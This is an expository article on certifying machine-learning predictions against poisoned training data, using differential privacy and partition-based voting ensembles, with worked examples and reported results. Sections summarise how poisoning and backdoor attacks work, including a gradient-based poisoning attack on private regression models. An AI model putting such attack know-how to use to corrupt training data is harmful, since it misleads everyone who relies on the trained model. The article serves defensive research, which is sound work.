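# Differential privacy and certified robustness to data poisoning: partitioned ensembles and DP-SGD

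## What does it mean to certify a model against poisoned training data?

In a data poisoning attack, someone changes a machine-learning model's training data in order to change what the trained model does. A certificate against poisoning is a proof that a limited amount of such tampering cannot alter a given prediction. One way to obtain such a proof is to use differential privacy, which was originally defined in 2006 to stop published statistics from revealing facts about the individuals in a dataset.

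Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that when a system learns from its users, an attacker may need only a user account to poison the training data. They tested a classifier that sorts IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. Trained on honest data, it misclassified 12% of the test reviews. After they added malicious records amounting to 3% of the training data, the error rose to 23%, even though the defender used the true averages of positive and negative reviews to filter out records far from them. Review data have many dimensions, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, which leaves room for harmful records that pass such a filter.

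The same kind of filter did much better on images of handwritten 1s and 7s, where none of the attacks that Steinhardt and his coauthors tried pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. But when the filter had to estimate the averages from the poisoned data, as any real filter must, the attack distorted those estimates and drove the error to 40%.

A defence that has survived the known attacks may still fail against a new one, and nobody can test every possible attack, which is why a proof is desirable. A proof matters more when the attacker wants something narrower than general damage. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which degrades the model's overall performance, from targeted poisoning, which aims at particular inputs and leaves overall performance unchanged. Backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also plants a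 pattern in the test input, are a further kind. A targeted attack can succeed completely without anyone noticing a change in the error rate.

### Counting the attacker's changes

Here, a record is a training example and its label. An attacker can insert, delete, replace, or relabel a record, and a proof must specify which of these changes it covers and how it counts them.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean training set T and the poisoned training set U, that is, by the number of records that appear in one of the sets and not in the other:

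$$|T \ominus U| = |(T \setminus U) \cup (U \setminus T)|$$

Suppose the clean set is {a, b, c, d}. If the attacker inserts e, the clean and poisoned sets differ only in e, so the attack has size 1. Deleting d is also an attack of size 1. Replacing d with d′ is an attack of size 2, because d is only in the clean set and d′ is only in the poisoned one. Relabelling a record is also an attack of size 2, because the label is part of the record, so a photograph labelled "cat" and the same photograph labelled "dog" are different records.

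The certified number depends on how changes to the training data are counted. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi certify half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions. If the attacker edits existing images instead, nine becomes four, because each edit counts as a deletion and an insertion. The same paper also reports 392 label flips on this dataset, a larger number mostly because the attacker is far weaker and can change only labels. Each flip counts once, and the learner can safely use all the images without their labels.

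Other works allow the attacker different kinds of changes. Steinhardt and his coauthors allow only insertions, arguing that systems constantly collect new reviews and feedback, while changing stored data would require breaking in. *Run-Off Election* (2023) allows insertions, deletions and modifications. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) allows only replacements, with separate limits on the number of records replaced, the change to each record's features and the change to its label. A certificate for R insertions or deletions always covers R/2 replacements, rounded down. The converse does not hold, because a proof about replacements covers only datasets of the original size. Below, R counts insertions plus deletions, except where a work counts replacements.

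Under all of these threat models, the proof must hold even if the attacker knows the training algorithm and the whole clean dataset.

### A certificate for one prediction

Write g(T, x) for the prediction on test input x after training on T. A certificate at x for R changes is a proof that

$$g(U, x) = g(T, x) \quad \text{for every } U \text{ with } |T \ominus U| \le R$$

Here g stands for training and prediction together. The attacker changes the data before training, so the proof has to cover every model that the training procedure could produce from a nearby dataset, not just one finished set of weights.

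When training is random, two runs on identical data can give different predictions, so the condition "the prediction does not change" can fail even without an attack. Levine and Feizi avoid this by sorting the data and fixing the random seeds, which makes training deterministic. The alternative is to keep the randomness and define g(T, x) as the class that random training on T most often predicts for x. That class depends only on T and x, so the definition applies again. In practice, the defender has to estimate the class probabilities from a finite number of runs, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

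The certified radius of x is the largest R for which the proof holds. It is a lower bound on how much poisoning the model can withstand. Sosnin and his coauthors call certification sound but incomplete, because whatever it declares robust is robust, but it can miss robustness that exists. A radius of 0 therefore means that the method found no proof, and one bad record may or may not be able to flip the prediction.

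Researchers sum up the radii over a test set. Here is an invented test set of five images:

| Test input | True label | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 7 |
| 2 | dog | dog | 4 |
| 3 | ship | ship | 2 |
| 4 | cat | cat | 0 |
| 5 | dog | cat | 9 |

Clean accuracy, the accuracy without any poisoning, is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Certified accuracy at R is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least R. At R = 2 inputs 1, 2 and 3 qualify, which gives 60%. At R = 3 the figure is 40%, at R = 5 it is 20%, and at R = 8 it is zero. Input 5 never counts, although it has the largest radius in the table, because its very stable prediction is wrong. (*Run-Off Election* uses the name "certified fraction" for the same quantity.)

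The median certified radius, which Levine and Feizi call median certified robustness, is the largest R at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. For the five images it is 2, whereas the ordinary median of the last column is 4. The name is slightly misleading because a misclassified input counts as a failure at every R, whatever its radius. A model with clean accuracy below 50% therefore has no median certified radius. For example, one of Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 models has a clean accuracy of 44.52%, and their results give no median for it.

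Certified accuracy is also pessimistic, because Levine and Feizi let the attacker choose a new set of up to R changes for each test input. In the table, three changes might be enough to flip input 3 and three different changes enough to flip input 4, so the certified accuracy at R = 3 counts neither input as correct. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset for all the inputs. Accuracy under any single attack of size R is therefore at least the certified accuracy at R, and it will often be higher.

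### Guarantees about average accuracy

The phrase "certified defense" was already in use for something else. What Steinhardt and his coauthors certify is an upper limit on the loss, averaged over test data, that any attacker could cause. Their defender first discards every record outside some permitted region F and then trains on what is left. Suppose the attacker adds poison amounting to a share α of the clean data, and suppose for the moment that the poison cannot influence F. Then for any choice of model parameters θ, the worst-case loss is at most approximately

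$$(\text{average loss of } \theta \text{ on the clean data}) + \alpha \cdot \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

where ℓ is the loss on a single record. The second term is the damage from the worst record that the filter would let through, multiplied by how much of it the attacker can afford. Since the bound holds for every θ, one can search for the θ that makes it smallest. For the handwritten 1s and 7s the procedure gives a limit of 7% error with 30% poison. The search also yields a candidate attack, which often comes close to the limit, so one can see how much slack the bound has.

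The word "approximately" is needed because the result assumes that the dataset is large enough for training loss to resemble test loss, and that the filter does not remove clean records that matter. A certificate for a single prediction does not require either assumption, or any assumption about where the data came from.

The larger difference is in what the attacker can still do. If a guarantee only limits error to 7%, an attacker who cares about one particular image may be able to place it among the 7%. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) introduced the word "pointwise" for defences that give each test point its own guarantee, and researchers now contrast pointwise guarantees with distributional ones, such as the 7% limit. Only pointwise guarantees help much against targeted poisoning. However, they cover only the inputs for which someone has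 computed them, and certified accuracy on a test set generalizes to future inputs only as well as any other test score.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certified prediction can still be wrong, as with input 5 in the table, because the definition compares g(U, x) with g(T, x) and does not use the true label.

The certificate also does not establish that the training data were clean. Published certified accuracies come from benchmark data assumed to be clean, but a defender in practice holds a dataset U that may already contain poison, and never sees the clean dataset T. The certificate is still useful, because the symmetric difference between T and U is the same in both directions. If the defender computes a radius of 9 on U, and the attacker made at most 9 changes to get from T to U, then T lies within the radius around U, and the prediction is the one that training on T would have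 given. If the attacker planted 500 records, the proof is still valid, but it covers only datasets within 9 changes of the corrupted U, which do not include T. The defender cannot tell from the certificate which case applies, and needs some outside reason to believe the attacker was limited, such as the cost of creating accounts.

### Differential privacy

The textbook chapter *Differential Privacy* (2024) motivates the definition of differential privacy with an imaginary company that announces its 25 employees earn $500,000 on average. After hiring a 26th employee, Rick, the company announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can now work out that Rick earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000, even though neither announcement mentions him. Differential privacy limits this leakage by randomizing the exact answer so that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any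 outcome.

Formally, a randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1 the probability of an outcome can grow by a factor of about 1.1, and at ε = 1 by about 2.7. If ε and δ are both 0, the output cannot depend on the data, so privacy is perfect but the model can learn nothing. The second parameter, δ, lets the probability exceed the bound set by ε by a small amount. Practitioners usually set δ well below 1/N, where N is the number of records.

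The meaning of "neighbouring" also depends on how changes are counted. Under add/remove adjacency, two datasets are neighbours if their symmetric difference has size 1. Under exchange adjacency, they have the same size and differ in one record, so their symmetric difference has size 2. Both conventions are common; the textbook chapter uses the first, and Sosnin and his coauthors use the second. Before comparing values of ε or turning one into a certificate, one has to check which convention each uses.

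A count is the simplest example. Suppose someone wants to publish how many records in a dataset carry the label "spam". Inserting or deleting one record changes the count by at most 1, so the count has sensitivity 1. The usual recipe, which NIST, the US standards institute, also describes, is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero, and to scale the noise to the sensitivity. With scale 1/ε the result is (ε, 0)-differentially private. To see why, let the true count be 100 in one dataset and 101 in its neighbour. The probability densities of publishing some number r in the two cases have the ratio

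$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon |r-101|}}{e^{-\varepsilon |r-100|}} = e^{\varepsilon(|r-100| - |r-101|)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

because the distances from r to 100 and to 101 can differ by at most 1. With ε = 0.5 the published number is off by 2 on average. It exceeds 100.5 with probability 0.39 if the true count is 100, and with probability 0.61 if it is 101. The ratio is 1.57, within the permitted e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. Someone who plants a single spam record can shift the odds that much and no further.

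Differential privacy is also immune to post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output is at least as private as the output itself. Let f be any function that does not use the data again. The event that f(M(D)) lands in some set S is the same as the event that M(D) lands in the set of outputs that f maps into S, which the definition already covers. If f is random, it can be treated as a random choice among fixed functions, and the inequality still holds after averaging over them. So if a training procedure is private in the weights it produces, every prediction from those weights has the same guarantee, for any test input and any number of predictions.

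Differential privacy still allows a model to learn general patterns from its data. In the textbook chapter's example, Rick is a smoker in a medical study in the early 1950s. The study finds that smoking causes cancer, and his insurer raises his premium. This harms Rick, but it does not count as a breach of his privacy because the study would have reached the same finding without his record. By the same reasoning, a private learner still learns patterns that appear in many records, even if one attacker supplied them all, so the definition protects only against a small number of poisoned records.

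A certificate and a privacy guarantee thus both limit how much an output can depend on a few records. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes the common intuition as wanting models that are not sensitive to a change in a single sample, and Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, derive pointwise certificates directly from differential privacy. The two definitions still differ in scope and strictness. A certificate concerns one dataset and one test input and requires exactly the same label after R changes, whereas differential privacy concerns all datasets and all events and allows probabilities to shift slightly after a single change. Deriving a certificate from differential privacy therefore requires extending the guarantee from one record to R (group privacy) and then showing that the total shift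 in probabilities is too small to put another class ahead.

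## How does a differential privacy guarantee limit what poisoned records can do?

Most attackers will change more than one record, and the guarantee of differential privacy weakens with every further change.

### Group privacy

Call the clean dataset D₀ and the poisoned one D_R. The attacker's changes lead from one to the other in single steps, through D₁, D₂ and so on, and each dataset in the chain is a neighbour of the next. Pick any set of trained models, for example all those that would let a certain spam message through, and let Pᵢ be the probability that training on Dᵢ produces one of them. The definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy applies to each step:

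$$P_1 \le e^{\varepsilon} P_0 + \delta$$

$$P_2 \le e^{\varepsilon} P_1 + \delta \le e^{2\varepsilon} P_0 + \delta(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$$

Each further step multiplies everything so far by e^ε and adds another δ. After R steps the δ terms form a geometric series, so

$$P_R \le e^{R\varepsilon} P_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{R\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

This property is called group privacy. The neighbour relation is symmetric, so the inequality also holds with P₀ and P_R exchanged, and it limits how far poisoning can raise or lower a probability. *Make Up Your Mind* (2016) credits the δ = 0 version to the 2006 paper on differential privacy by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith. *The Cost of Privacy* (2019) uses the general version for learners that sample their training data with replacement. A record can appear r times in such a sample, so changing that record amounts to r changes.

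With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the two parts of the bound grow as follows:

| Records changed (R) | Factor on the probability | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 0.00016 |
| 50 | 148 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 2.09 |

The bound in the last row is useless because no probability can exceed 1. For most outcomes, the bound becomes useless with fewer changes than that. For example, if clean training produces a harmful model with probability 1%, the bound passes 100% at 46 changes.

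Under add/remove adjacency, replacing a record takes one removal and one addition, so it is covered by group privacy at distance 2, as *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) notes. If a learner has ε = 0.1, each replacement can therefore change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.2.

### A bound on the attacker's expected success

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on what poisoning can achieve. Their attacker scores each trained model with a cost function C, where a low cost means success. For example, C could be the squared distance from the model parameters the attacker wants, or the model's loss on chosen inputs with the labels the attacker wants them to receive. Because training is random, the attacker tries to minimize J(D), the expected value of C for a model trained on D.

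For a learner with δ = 0 and a cost that is never negative, they prove that

$$J(D_R) \ge e^{-R\varepsilon} J(D_0)$$

where a modified record counts as one change, like an added or deleted one. The proof writes the expected cost as an integral over thresholds:

$$J(D) = \int_0^\infty \Pr[C > a]\; da$$

Differential privacy applies to every event, so changing one record can shrink the probability that the attacker's cost exceeds a threshold a by at most a factor of e^ε. When the cost is nonnegative, its expected value is the integral of this probability over a, so one change shrinks the expected cost by at most the same factor, and R changes shrink it by at most e^(Rε). An attacker who wants to maximize loss has a negative cost, and in that case, by the theorem, R changes can multiply the expected loss by at most e^(Rε).

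The theorem implies that an attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε records, rounded up, to divide the expected cost by τ. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 records, and dividing it by ten takes at least 24. At ε = 1, the minimums are 1 and 3.

If δ is positive, the theorem needs an upper limit C̄ on the cost, because differential privacy leaves events of probability δ unconstrained, and an unlimited cost could come entirely from such events. The bound becomes

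$$J(D_R) \ge e^{-R\varepsilon}\left(J(D_0) + \frac{\bar{C}\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right) - \frac{\bar{C}\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

With δ = 0, the right-hand side is always above zero, so no attack succeeds completely. With a positive δ, the right-hand side reaches zero after finitely many changes. For example, if ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and the clean cost is half of the maximum, the theorem no longer rules out complete success once an attacker changes 86 records.

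Ma and his coauthors assume the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise values that the learner will draw. The last restriction is essential because an attacker who knew these values in advance would face a deterministic learner and could choose records to suit that one run.

### Attacks on private regression models

The same paper tests how close a real attack gets to the bound. The attack targets logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes, and ridge regression, which predicts a number. Each is tested in two private versions. Output perturbation trains the model normally and then adds noise to its parameters, while objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimizes.

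The attack first chooses which records to poison, then adjusts them by gradient descent to minimize the expected value of its objective. It leaves the number of records unchanged and keeps each record's features within the size limit that private learners assume, so that the poison does not stand out. The variant that was generally most effective first let every record change, subject to a small penalty, then chose to poison those that had changed most. It also computed its gradients using the noisy learner rather than a noise-free copy.

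On an artificial dataset of 317 points in two dimensions, with ε = 0.1, this variant reached the following expected costs (lower is better for the attacker):

| Attacker's aim | 10 records poisoned | All 317 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on chosen inputs | −0.60 | −1.79 |
| Give chosen inputs the attacker's labels | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Produce chosen model parameters | 3.43 | 1.20 |

For the two aims with non-negative costs, the theorem allows 10 changes to cut the cost to 37% of its clean value, and 317 changes to cut it by a factor of more than ten trillion. This is a much weaker guarantee than Ma and colleagues' conclusion that ten poisoned records are too few to reduce the cost significantly.

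They also attacked two real datasets, poisoning between 20 and 100 records. The first contained six measurements for each of 310 orthopaedic patients, and the private model (logistic regression, ε = 0.1) was trained to detect abnormal vertebrae. The attacker wanted it to classify a cluster of ten similar abnormal patients as normal. For both kinds of perturbation, the attack pushed the attacker's expected loss below ln 2 (about 0.69), the value for a model that is undecided about these patients. The second dataset described 1,598 red wines, and the attacker wanted ridge regression with ε = 1 to give a top score to one of the worst. Poisoning 100 wines, 6.3% of the data, reduced the attacker's loss effectively. With that many poisoned records at ε = 1, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, since e^(−100) is zero to more than forty decimal places.

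In all these experiments the attack fell short of the bound. The paper says this may be because the bound uses only the privacy property and ignores how the victim learns, or because the attack is not good enough. The first reason probably explains much of the gap. When the attacker could move all 317 points, it no longer had to choose which ones to poison, yet the cost of forcing the chosen labels still stopped at 0.32. The bound has to hold for every learner with the same ε, so it cannot take into account that this one is a regularized linear model with bounded inputs.

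The gap between the attack's result and the bound narrowed when Ma and his coauthors weakened the privacy from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.5, with 100 poisoned points. For a non-negative cost, the bound at ε = 0.1 is already about 0.005% of the clean cost, so it can hardly fall further. The gap must therefore have narrowed because the attack works better when the learner adds less noise.

### From the bound to a certificate for one prediction

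An expected cost is an average, and Liu and colleagues class this result as a statistical guarantee, in contrast to a pointwise one. But the same argument covers a single prediction. Let the cost be 1 if the trained model assigns the test input x to class c, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability p_c that a randomly trained model predicts c, so for δ = 0, R changes can move this probability only within the range

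$$e^{-R\varepsilon} p_c \;\le\; p_c' \;\le\; e^{R\varepsilon} p_c$$

Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely class on the clean data and p₂ that of the second most likely. The attacker would like to lower the first and raise the second. The most likely class is certain to stay ahead if its lowest possible value is above the runner-up's highest:

$$e^{-R\varepsilon} p_1 > e^{R\varepsilon} p_2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

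Suppose that 90% of random trainings predict "cat" for a photograph and 10% predict "dog". The ratio of these probabilities is 9, and its natural logarithm is 2.197. Dividing by 2ε gives a limit of 10.99 when ε = 0.1, so the certificate covers 10 changed records. When ε = 1, the limit is 1.099, and the certificate covers 1. The formula does not include the size of the training set, so for the same ε and probabilities, the certificate covers the same number of changed records whether the set has a thousand records or a million.

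Xie, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, derive the condition with δ included. They study federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data, and in the main version of their result R counts malicious users instead of records:

$$R < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \ln\frac{p_1(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{p_2(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

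With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the photograph keeps its radius of 10, but a nonzero δ limits how large a radius can be. If every random training run predicted "cat", the formula would certify any number of changes with δ = 0, but at most 46 with δ = 0.00001.

For fixed p₁ and p₂, a smaller ε gives a larger certified radius, but in practice the radius may still shrink. Xie and her coauthors explain that strong privacy takes a lot of noise, which makes the model less accurate and brings p₁ and p₂ closer together. If halving ε to 0.05 turned the 90–10 split into 60–40, for example, the radius would fall from 10 to 4. In their experiments, moderately strong privacy improved certified predictions and very strong privacy could harm them, whereas the lower bound on the attacker's cost always improved with stronger privacy.

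### What a loose conversion wastes

The radius of 10 for the photograph is lower than necessary. The condition fails at R = 11 because the guarantee allows "cat" to fall to 0.9 × e^(−1.1) = 0.2996 and "dog" to rise to 0.1 × e^(1.1) = 0.3004. If these are the only two classes, these changes cannot happen together, because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

It is enough to bound "dog" alone. As long as 0.1 × e^(0.1R) is below 0.5, "cat" keeps its majority. At R = 16 the value is 0.495 and at R = 17 it is 0.547, so the certified radius is 16. The model, the data and ε are the same as before, and the certificate is 60% larger only because the second calculation does not throw away a fact about probabilities. (With ε = 1, both calculations give 1.)

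With more than two classes, one can bound the combined probability of everything except the top class, which leads to the condition

$$e^{R\varepsilon}(1 - p_1 + p_2) < 1$$

The original condition sometimes certifies more changes than this one. Suppose p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.01 and the remaining probability is spread over about fifty classes. At ε = 0.1, the new condition certifies 6 changes and the original certifies 19. A defender can compute both radii and keep the larger, because both are proven.

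*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the learner by its privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, instead of by a single pair (ε, δ). It chooses ε separately for the top class and the runner-up to get the strongest bound for each. When δ is 0, both of the conditions above are special cases of its theorem. The paper argues that earlier certificates were weaker than necessary because they described privacy too coarsely. Group privacy can also make the bound looser than necessary, because it assumes the worst case for each of the R changes.

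So a certificate based on differential privacy may be small because of the learner or because of the arithmetic used to derive the certificate.

### One trained model and the distribution over models

These results all concern the distribution over models that randomized training could produce. A model that is trained once and deployed is a single draw from that distribution.

For the photograph, a single model trained on clean data answers "dog" with probability 0.1. This probability is at most 0.27 after 10 changes to the training data and at most 0.495 after 16, the full certified radius. At that radius the majority prediction provably remains "cat", but the chance that the deployed model answers "dog" may be almost one half. Because the randomness is in the training, a model that gets this photograph wrong will normally get it wrong every time.

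Differential privacy does bound the expected error of a single model. Xie and colleagues add an upper limit to the theorem of Ma and his coauthors. Applied to the error rate on a test set, with δ = 0, this limit means that R changes to the training data can multiply the expected error by at most e^(Rε). With ε = 0.1 and a clean error of 5%, ten changes can raise the expected error to at most 13.6%. The user of one model cannot tell from this bound whether a particular prediction is safe.

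*Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, 2023) shows that retraining a differentially private model on the same data can drastically change its output for a given input. The analysis covers output perturbation, objective perturbation and DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradients during training. In all three, models trained at the same privacy level disagreed more when that level was higher, and the disagreement affected some individuals and demographic groups more than others. Inputs on which the models disagree are also the ones with p₁ close to p₂, so they have small certified radii or none.

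To give a fixed prediction with a certificate, the defender has to output what most random training runs would predict. Liu and colleagues estimate this by training private models independently and counting their votes. From the counts, they calculate a lower confidence limit for p₁ and an upper one for p₂, then search for the largest R at which the certificate still holds. The method abstains if the lower limit for p₁ is not above the upper limit for p₂.

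Estimating p₁ from a sample of models reduces the certified radius. If 90 of 100 models vote "cat", a standard 95% confidence interval for p₁ starts at about 0.82. With two classes and ε = 0.1, the basic condition then certifies 7 changes, compared with 10 if p₁ were known to be 0.9. Using more models narrows the interval but requires more training.

The defender can also average the models' confidence scores, as Xie and colleagues do, and choose the class with the highest average. The same bounds apply, because an expected score obeys the same inequality as a probability. But voting and averaging can choose different classes, so a certificate for one does not apply to the other. For example, if three models favour "cat" with a score of 0.51 and two favour "dog" with 0.99, "cat" wins the vote but "dog" has the higher average.

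Training many models does not weaken the certificate, because p₁ and p₂ describe a single random training run and the formula uses the ε of that run. The people in the data do lose privacy, however, since publishing 100 models with ε = 0.1 each can bring the total ε to 10.

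## How does voting among models trained on separate parts of the data give a certificate?

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2021, splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one sub-model on each, and predicts the class that gets the most votes. A poisoned record can influence only the sub-model trained on its part, so an attacker with few records can change only a few votes. DPA gives an exact certificate without adding noise, whereas a certificate based on group privacy needs noise in training, and the defender has to estimate the class probabilities from many noisy runs.

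### The algorithm

The defender first needs a hash function h, which is a fixed rule for turning a record into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. The remainder after division by k decides which part the record joins:

$$P_i = \{t \in T : h(t) \equiv i \pmod{k}\}$$

With k = 50, an image whose pixel values add up to 104,729 goes into part 29, because dividing 104,729 by 50 leaves a remainder of 29. Pixel sums are much larger than k, so the remainders spread fairly evenly and the parts have similar sizes.

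The defender then trains a sub-model on each part, using the same learning algorithm. To classify a test input x, the defender counts the number n_c(x) of sub-models that predict each class c and outputs the class with the highest count. This is a plurality vote, so the winning class does not need a majority. The classes are numbered, and the lowest-numbered class wins a tie.

The hash must depend only on the record itself, so that inserting, deleting or reordering records cannot move any other record to a different part. If the defender instead assigned the first record to part 1, the second to part 2, and so on, an attacker who inserted one record at the start would push every later record into the next part, and all k sub-models could change. A hash that used the size of the training set would have the same weakness, because every insertion changes the size.

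The hash does not have to be secret. An attacker who knows it can choose which parts to poison, but the proof already covers the most damaging choice, which is to put every poisoned record in a different part. Records with the same remainder go to the same part, so even a thousand poisoned ones can change only one vote.

Training also has to be deterministic, because a part that the attacker has not touched must produce the same sub-model with or without the attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the records and fix the random seeds. They give each part its own seed, because sub-models with a common seed tend to make the same mistakes. In one experiment with 3,000 sub-models on handwritten digits, separate seeds raised the vote's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.9%, even though the individual sub-models became slightly less accurate.

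Anything computed from the whole training set can also let one poisoned record affect more than one sub-model. Image classifiers usually rescale their inputs using constants such as the average pixel value. The code that Levine and Feizi started from took these constants from the full training set, even when it trained on a small subset. One poisoned record would have changed the inputs of every sub-model, so Levine and Feizi compute the constants separately for each part.

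### The theorem and its proof

Let c be the class that wins the vote on the clean data. The certified radius is

$$R(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c(x) - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'}(x) + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the indicator 𝟙[c′ < c] is 1 if the rival class c′ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In words, the radius is half of the winner's lead over its strongest rival, rounded down, after giving one extra vote to any rival that wins ties. The theorem is that g(U, x) = c for every poisoned dataset U with |T ⊖ U| ≤ R(x).

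The proof first shows that at most R votes can change between T and U. Each inserted or deleted record affects only the one part it hashes to, so R insertions and deletions alter at most R parts. Every other part contains the same records in T and U, and because training is deterministic and ignores the order of the records, its sub-model casts the same vote.

A changed vote can take one vote away from c and give one to a rival c′, which narrows the lead by at most two. After R changes, the lead over c′ is therefore at least

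$$n_c(x) - n_{c'}(x) - 2R$$

Class c still wins if this is at least 1 for rivals that win ties and at least 0 for the others. Solving for R gives the formula.

Suppose k = 50, and 30 sub-models vote "cat", 12 vote "dog" and 8 vote for other classes, so "cat" leads by 18. In the worst case, nine poisoned records switch nine votes from "cat" to "dog", producing a 21 to 21 tie. If "cat" wins ties, the prediction stays the same and the radius is 9. If "dog" wins ties, the radius is 8, because eight switched votes still leave "cat" ahead by 22 to 20.

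With group privacy, every further change multiplies the bound on a probability by e^ε. Here, every further change costs at most two votes, regardless of how many came before. The defender also needs no confidence interval, since the k votes are the complete result and not a sample from a larger population. (The ensemble does become a private mechanism if one of its sub-models, chosen at random, gives the answer.)

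The certificate also covers backdoor attacks, provided that the pattern added to the test input would not fool the model without poisoned training data, as Wang and Feizi (2023) explain in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*. The defender computes the radius for the input as it arrives, including the pattern. If an ensemble trained on clean data would classify that input correctly, R poisoned records cannot change the answer.

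### Results on three image datasets

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The radii below count insertions and deletions:

| Dataset | k | Average records per part | Accuracy of one sub-model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
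| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The MNIST radius of 448 is about 0.75% of the training set, while the CIFAR-10 radius of 9 is about 0.02%. The difference comes mostly from how much a sub-model can learn from a small part of the data. A sub-model trained on 50 digits classifies 77% of new digits correctly, while one trained on 1,000 photographs classifies only 56% of new photographs correctly.

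Voting makes up for much of this weakness if the sub-models make different mistakes. With k = 3,000 on MNIST, a typical sub-model is wrong about half of the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. Levine and Feizi note that if the errors were uncorrelated, the vote would be almost perfect whenever the sub-models were right more than half of the time. The CIFAR-10 sub-models with k = 50 are right more than half of the time, but their vote is right for only 70% of the images, so many of them must be failing on the same images.

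Simple preprocessing can also help. The traffic signs were photographed in very different lighting, and a small part of the data may not contain every sign in every light. Evening out the brightness of the images raised the median radius for k = 50 from 20 to 23 and clean accuracy from 89.20% to 91.84%.

These results are from 2021, but researchers still use DPA as a baseline. In 2026, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* compared its certificates for DP-SGD with those of DPA ensembles of 100 sub-models on CIFAR-10 and up to 200 on MNIST. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, call DPA the most prominent method based on partitioning and voting.

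### Choosing the number of parts

No radius can exceed k/2, because even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only k. With 50 sub-models the limit is 25 changes, however good the sub-models are. Raising k lifts this ceiling, but it also leaves fewer records for each sub-model. Apart from ties and rounding, the radius is

$$R(x) \approx \frac{k}{2}\,(s_1 - s_2)$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the winner's and the runner-up's shares of the vote. A larger k increases the first factor and usually decreases the second.

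On MNIST with k = 1,200, half of the test images are classified correctly with a lead of at least 896 votes, or 75% of the total. With k = 3,000, that lead is 1,018 votes, or only 34% of the total. Training 2.5 times as many sub-models therefore increased the median radius by 14%. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 reduced the lead from 36% of the votes to 4%, and the median radius fell.

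The median alone makes k = 250 look worse than it is. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and reported certified accuracy at several attack sizes:

| Insertions and deletions (R) | k = 50 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 70.15% | 55.84% |
| 10 | 46.44% | 44.31% |
| 20 | 19.36% | 34.01% |
| 50 | 0% (above the ceiling) | 13.55% |

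Someone who expects at most ten poisoned records should choose 50 parts, and someone who expects twenty should choose 250. But with 250 parts, accuracy is 14 percentage points lower than with 50 even when no records are poisoned, and the guarantee against twenty poisoned records covers a third of the images.

 

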